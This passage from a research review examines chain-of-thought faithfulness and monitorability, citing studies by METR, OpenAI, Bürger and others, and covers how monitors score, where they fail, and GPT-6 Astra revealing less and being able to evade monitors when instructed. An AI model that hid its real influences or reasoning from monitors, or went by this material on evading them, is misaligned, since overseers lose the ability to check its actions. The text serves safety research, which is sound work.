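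This too can hold without faithfulness. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives an invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model fails to solve a problem, then writes that "a divine inspiration" has given it the answer 23. The chain is unfaithful because it leaves out the clue that was in the prompt, but any reader can tell that the model didn't solve the problem. System C is the opposite case, because its answer depends on the written sum, but a monitor looking for signs of the note would find only ordinary arithmetic.

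### Whether explanations improve prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of two-option questions. Most pairs came from real records, such as those of patients who might have heart disease, and the two records differed in at most two features. Five predictor models saw the tested model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

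$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, this normalized simulatability gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the unadjusted gain from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

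An explanation might help simply because it gives a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
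| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations improved prediction more than borrowed ones in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of that gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were explaining. Most of the improvement is therefore not evidence that an explanation describes that process.

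The averages also include badly misleading explanations. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The average gain on these dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

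People may benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

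Language models given the same prediction task gained much more. The weaker of the two judge models improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. Part of this gain may come from guessing more often. The weaker judge began at 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which is below chance and suggests that declining to guess counted as an error. Explanations that GPT-4 and two other models wrote after answering helped the judges slightly more than chains of thought did. These explanations cannot have influenced the answers, so an explanation can improve prediction without passing any influence test. Hong and Roth also say that a useful explanation may be post-hoc.

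These studies used questions that researchers had chosen beforehand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread what a line of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. When they searched reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought. A search for surprises will find cases that are harder to predict than average, but hint tests may have the opposite bias. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points in a hint setting and only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

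### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a set of monitorability evaluations that other researchers have since adopted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of them and describes three types. Intervention evaluations change the prompt and test whether the monitor can identify the influence of the change. Process evaluations test whether the reasoning reveals steps that the task requires. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict a property of the final response without seeing it.

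For outcome properties, the score is the geometric mean of sensitivity, the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 40% specificity would score $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

Interventions are harder to score because nobody knows which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% with it. At most a quarter of the answers in the hinted runs would have occurred anyway, so the hint must account for at least

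$$R = \frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

of them. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in a share $\pi$ of these answers, the sensitivity score is $\pi / R$, up to a maximum of 1. A monitor that finds it in 30% of them scores 0.4. As Bürger and colleagues point out, a model could get a perfect score by claiming that everything in the prompt had influenced it, so this score needs a check for false alarms as well.

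*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. A comparison between models should therefore account for the length of their reasoning.

### METR's experiment with difficult clues

METR's 2025 study began with Anthropic's finding that models often fail to mention a hint they have used. METR suspected this was partly because the hints were easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything, but it may have to write out its reasoning if the hint is a sum or a puzzle.

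The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. They also estimated how likely the model was to work out each clue without a chain of thought, and classed the clue as requiring one if that probability was 1% or less.

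In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out. By the stricter standard of whether they mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even when the clues were complex.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the final output, but not the clue, and asked it whether the model being tested had really solved the problem. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the models could understand the clue immediately, o3 detected its use 99% of the time on average. Unfaithful chains of thought can therefore be highly monitorable, at least for whether the model used a clue.

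The setting probably made detection easier. The runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, while those without clues used problems it had solved before, so o3 may have relied partly on how well the mathematics was going. METR acknowledges that the two groups came from different distributions. The prompt also pushed the models to use the clues, because otherwise they usually ignored them.

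False alarms would matter more in ordinary use. If only 1% of chains used a clue, the share of flagged chains that really did so would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.993}{0.01 \times 0.993 + 0.99 \times 0.038} \approx 21\%$$

and about four out of five flags would be wrong.

### What necessity guarantees

METR's results fit a more general argument. If a model can do a task only by writing out steps, some of the necessary computation must pass through the chain of thought. A monitor then has a chance of finding it there, whereas a model that doesn't need written steps could leave it out entirely.

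Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, a monitor may not be able to understand what it writes. According to METR, the reasoning has to be represented somehow, but not necessarily in an intelligible form. The usual test of whether a model needs written reasoning compares its answers after writing with its immediate answers, which doesn't distinguish needing the words from needing extra tokens. The filler experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that a model might fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed with filler from which a monitor could learn nothing. Testers should therefore try filler before they conclude that a model needs the content of its written steps.

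The argument also doesn't cover everything that influences a difficult answer. A model might need to write out a calculation about a patient's laboratory results but take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it. METR makes a similar exception for simple behaviours, such as considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé.

Bürger and colleagues tested this exception in October 2026. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B chose among 10 thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with and without it. To ensure the chain of thought was necessary, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. A judge model then checked whether the chain used the fact in its reasoning rather than just mentioning it.

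The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the chains of thought included either as a reason. On another set of medical questions, monitorability was also low for sex and age. The model needed its chain of thought in all these cases, so it cannot have had the diagnosis beforehand and written the chain only to justify it.

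The model might have written out the hard part of the diagnosis and then taken the patient's sex into account separately when it answered. To test this, the researchers stopped chains written without the fact at the point where the model settled on its answer. They then added the fact to the prompt while keeping the written steps and their activations fixed. The direct effect of adding the fact this way was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the written steps or their activations, even though the chain of thought didn't state that influence.

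The experiment used harmless influences and models of at most 31 billion parameters. It also assumes that a fact with a measurable effect on the diagnosis is important enough to mention, though some people would disagree when the fact only slightly shifts the odds. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps devoted to it, as METR's difficult clues did, but they did not test this.

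Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to answer correctly, the text may not show when it reached its answer. In Li and colleagues' study of nine open models, the text and the internal estimate of the answer often agreed least in the settings where chains of thought improved performance most.

### As models do more without writing

The necessity argument applies only to tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning, and many tasks don't require that. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 100 papers, which found that chains of thought consistently helped with mathematics and symbolic problems but made little or no difference on many other tasks.

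Even in mathematics, fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. In a December 2025 experiment by Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the competition problems without written reasoning. A monitor that relied on such problems being too hard to solve without writing would already fail on the ones it solved this way.

Looped transformers could speed this up. They run the same layers several times before writing each token, so they can do more consecutive steps internally than ordinary transformers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, though they were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

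### Where readers do no better than chance

At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues presented a testbed of nine tasks in which reading the chain of thought is not enough. Some require predicting what the model will do next, and others require determining whether an intervention affected it. Their paper, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), reports that human reviewers and leading language models often did no better than chance, even after the researchers had optimized the models' instructions. A combination of methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where the researchers compared the two.

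Some of the other methods use the model's activations, but one only counts how often words appear. On new kinds of examples, activation probes and word counts often did better than language models reading the text. At least some of the chains of thought therefore contained useful information that the language models missed, so a low score can be due to the monitor as well as the chain of thought.

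The researchers chose these tasks because reading the chain of thought fails on them, so the results can't show how often it fails in general. An earlier version of the paper, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* (2026), acknowledges that language models can often handle simple detection tasks. Its five tasks included recognizing sycophancy, which a monitor might be expected to do, but also predicting when the model would stop reasoning, which few people would expect a chain of thought to reveal.

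### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI also concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and says this finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them.

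OpenAI's standard evaluations also showed lower monitorability, according to a passage of Astra's system card quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). Shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, in another passage that appears in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

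Astra could be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned, and that it received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the system that raised those flags relied on chains of thought, some of the reduction could come from Astra revealing less in them.

A developer who had measured monitorability on Sol could not have assumed the same result for Astra. A claim based on such a measurement should therefore specify the model, the property and the date. Using METR's results, for example, a developer could write: "In August 2025, a monitor based on o3 caught 99.3% of runs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3-235B used a clue to a mathematics problem, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs without one." This statement would still be true after September 2026, but it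 would not be evidence about whether a monitor could catch Astra using such a clue.
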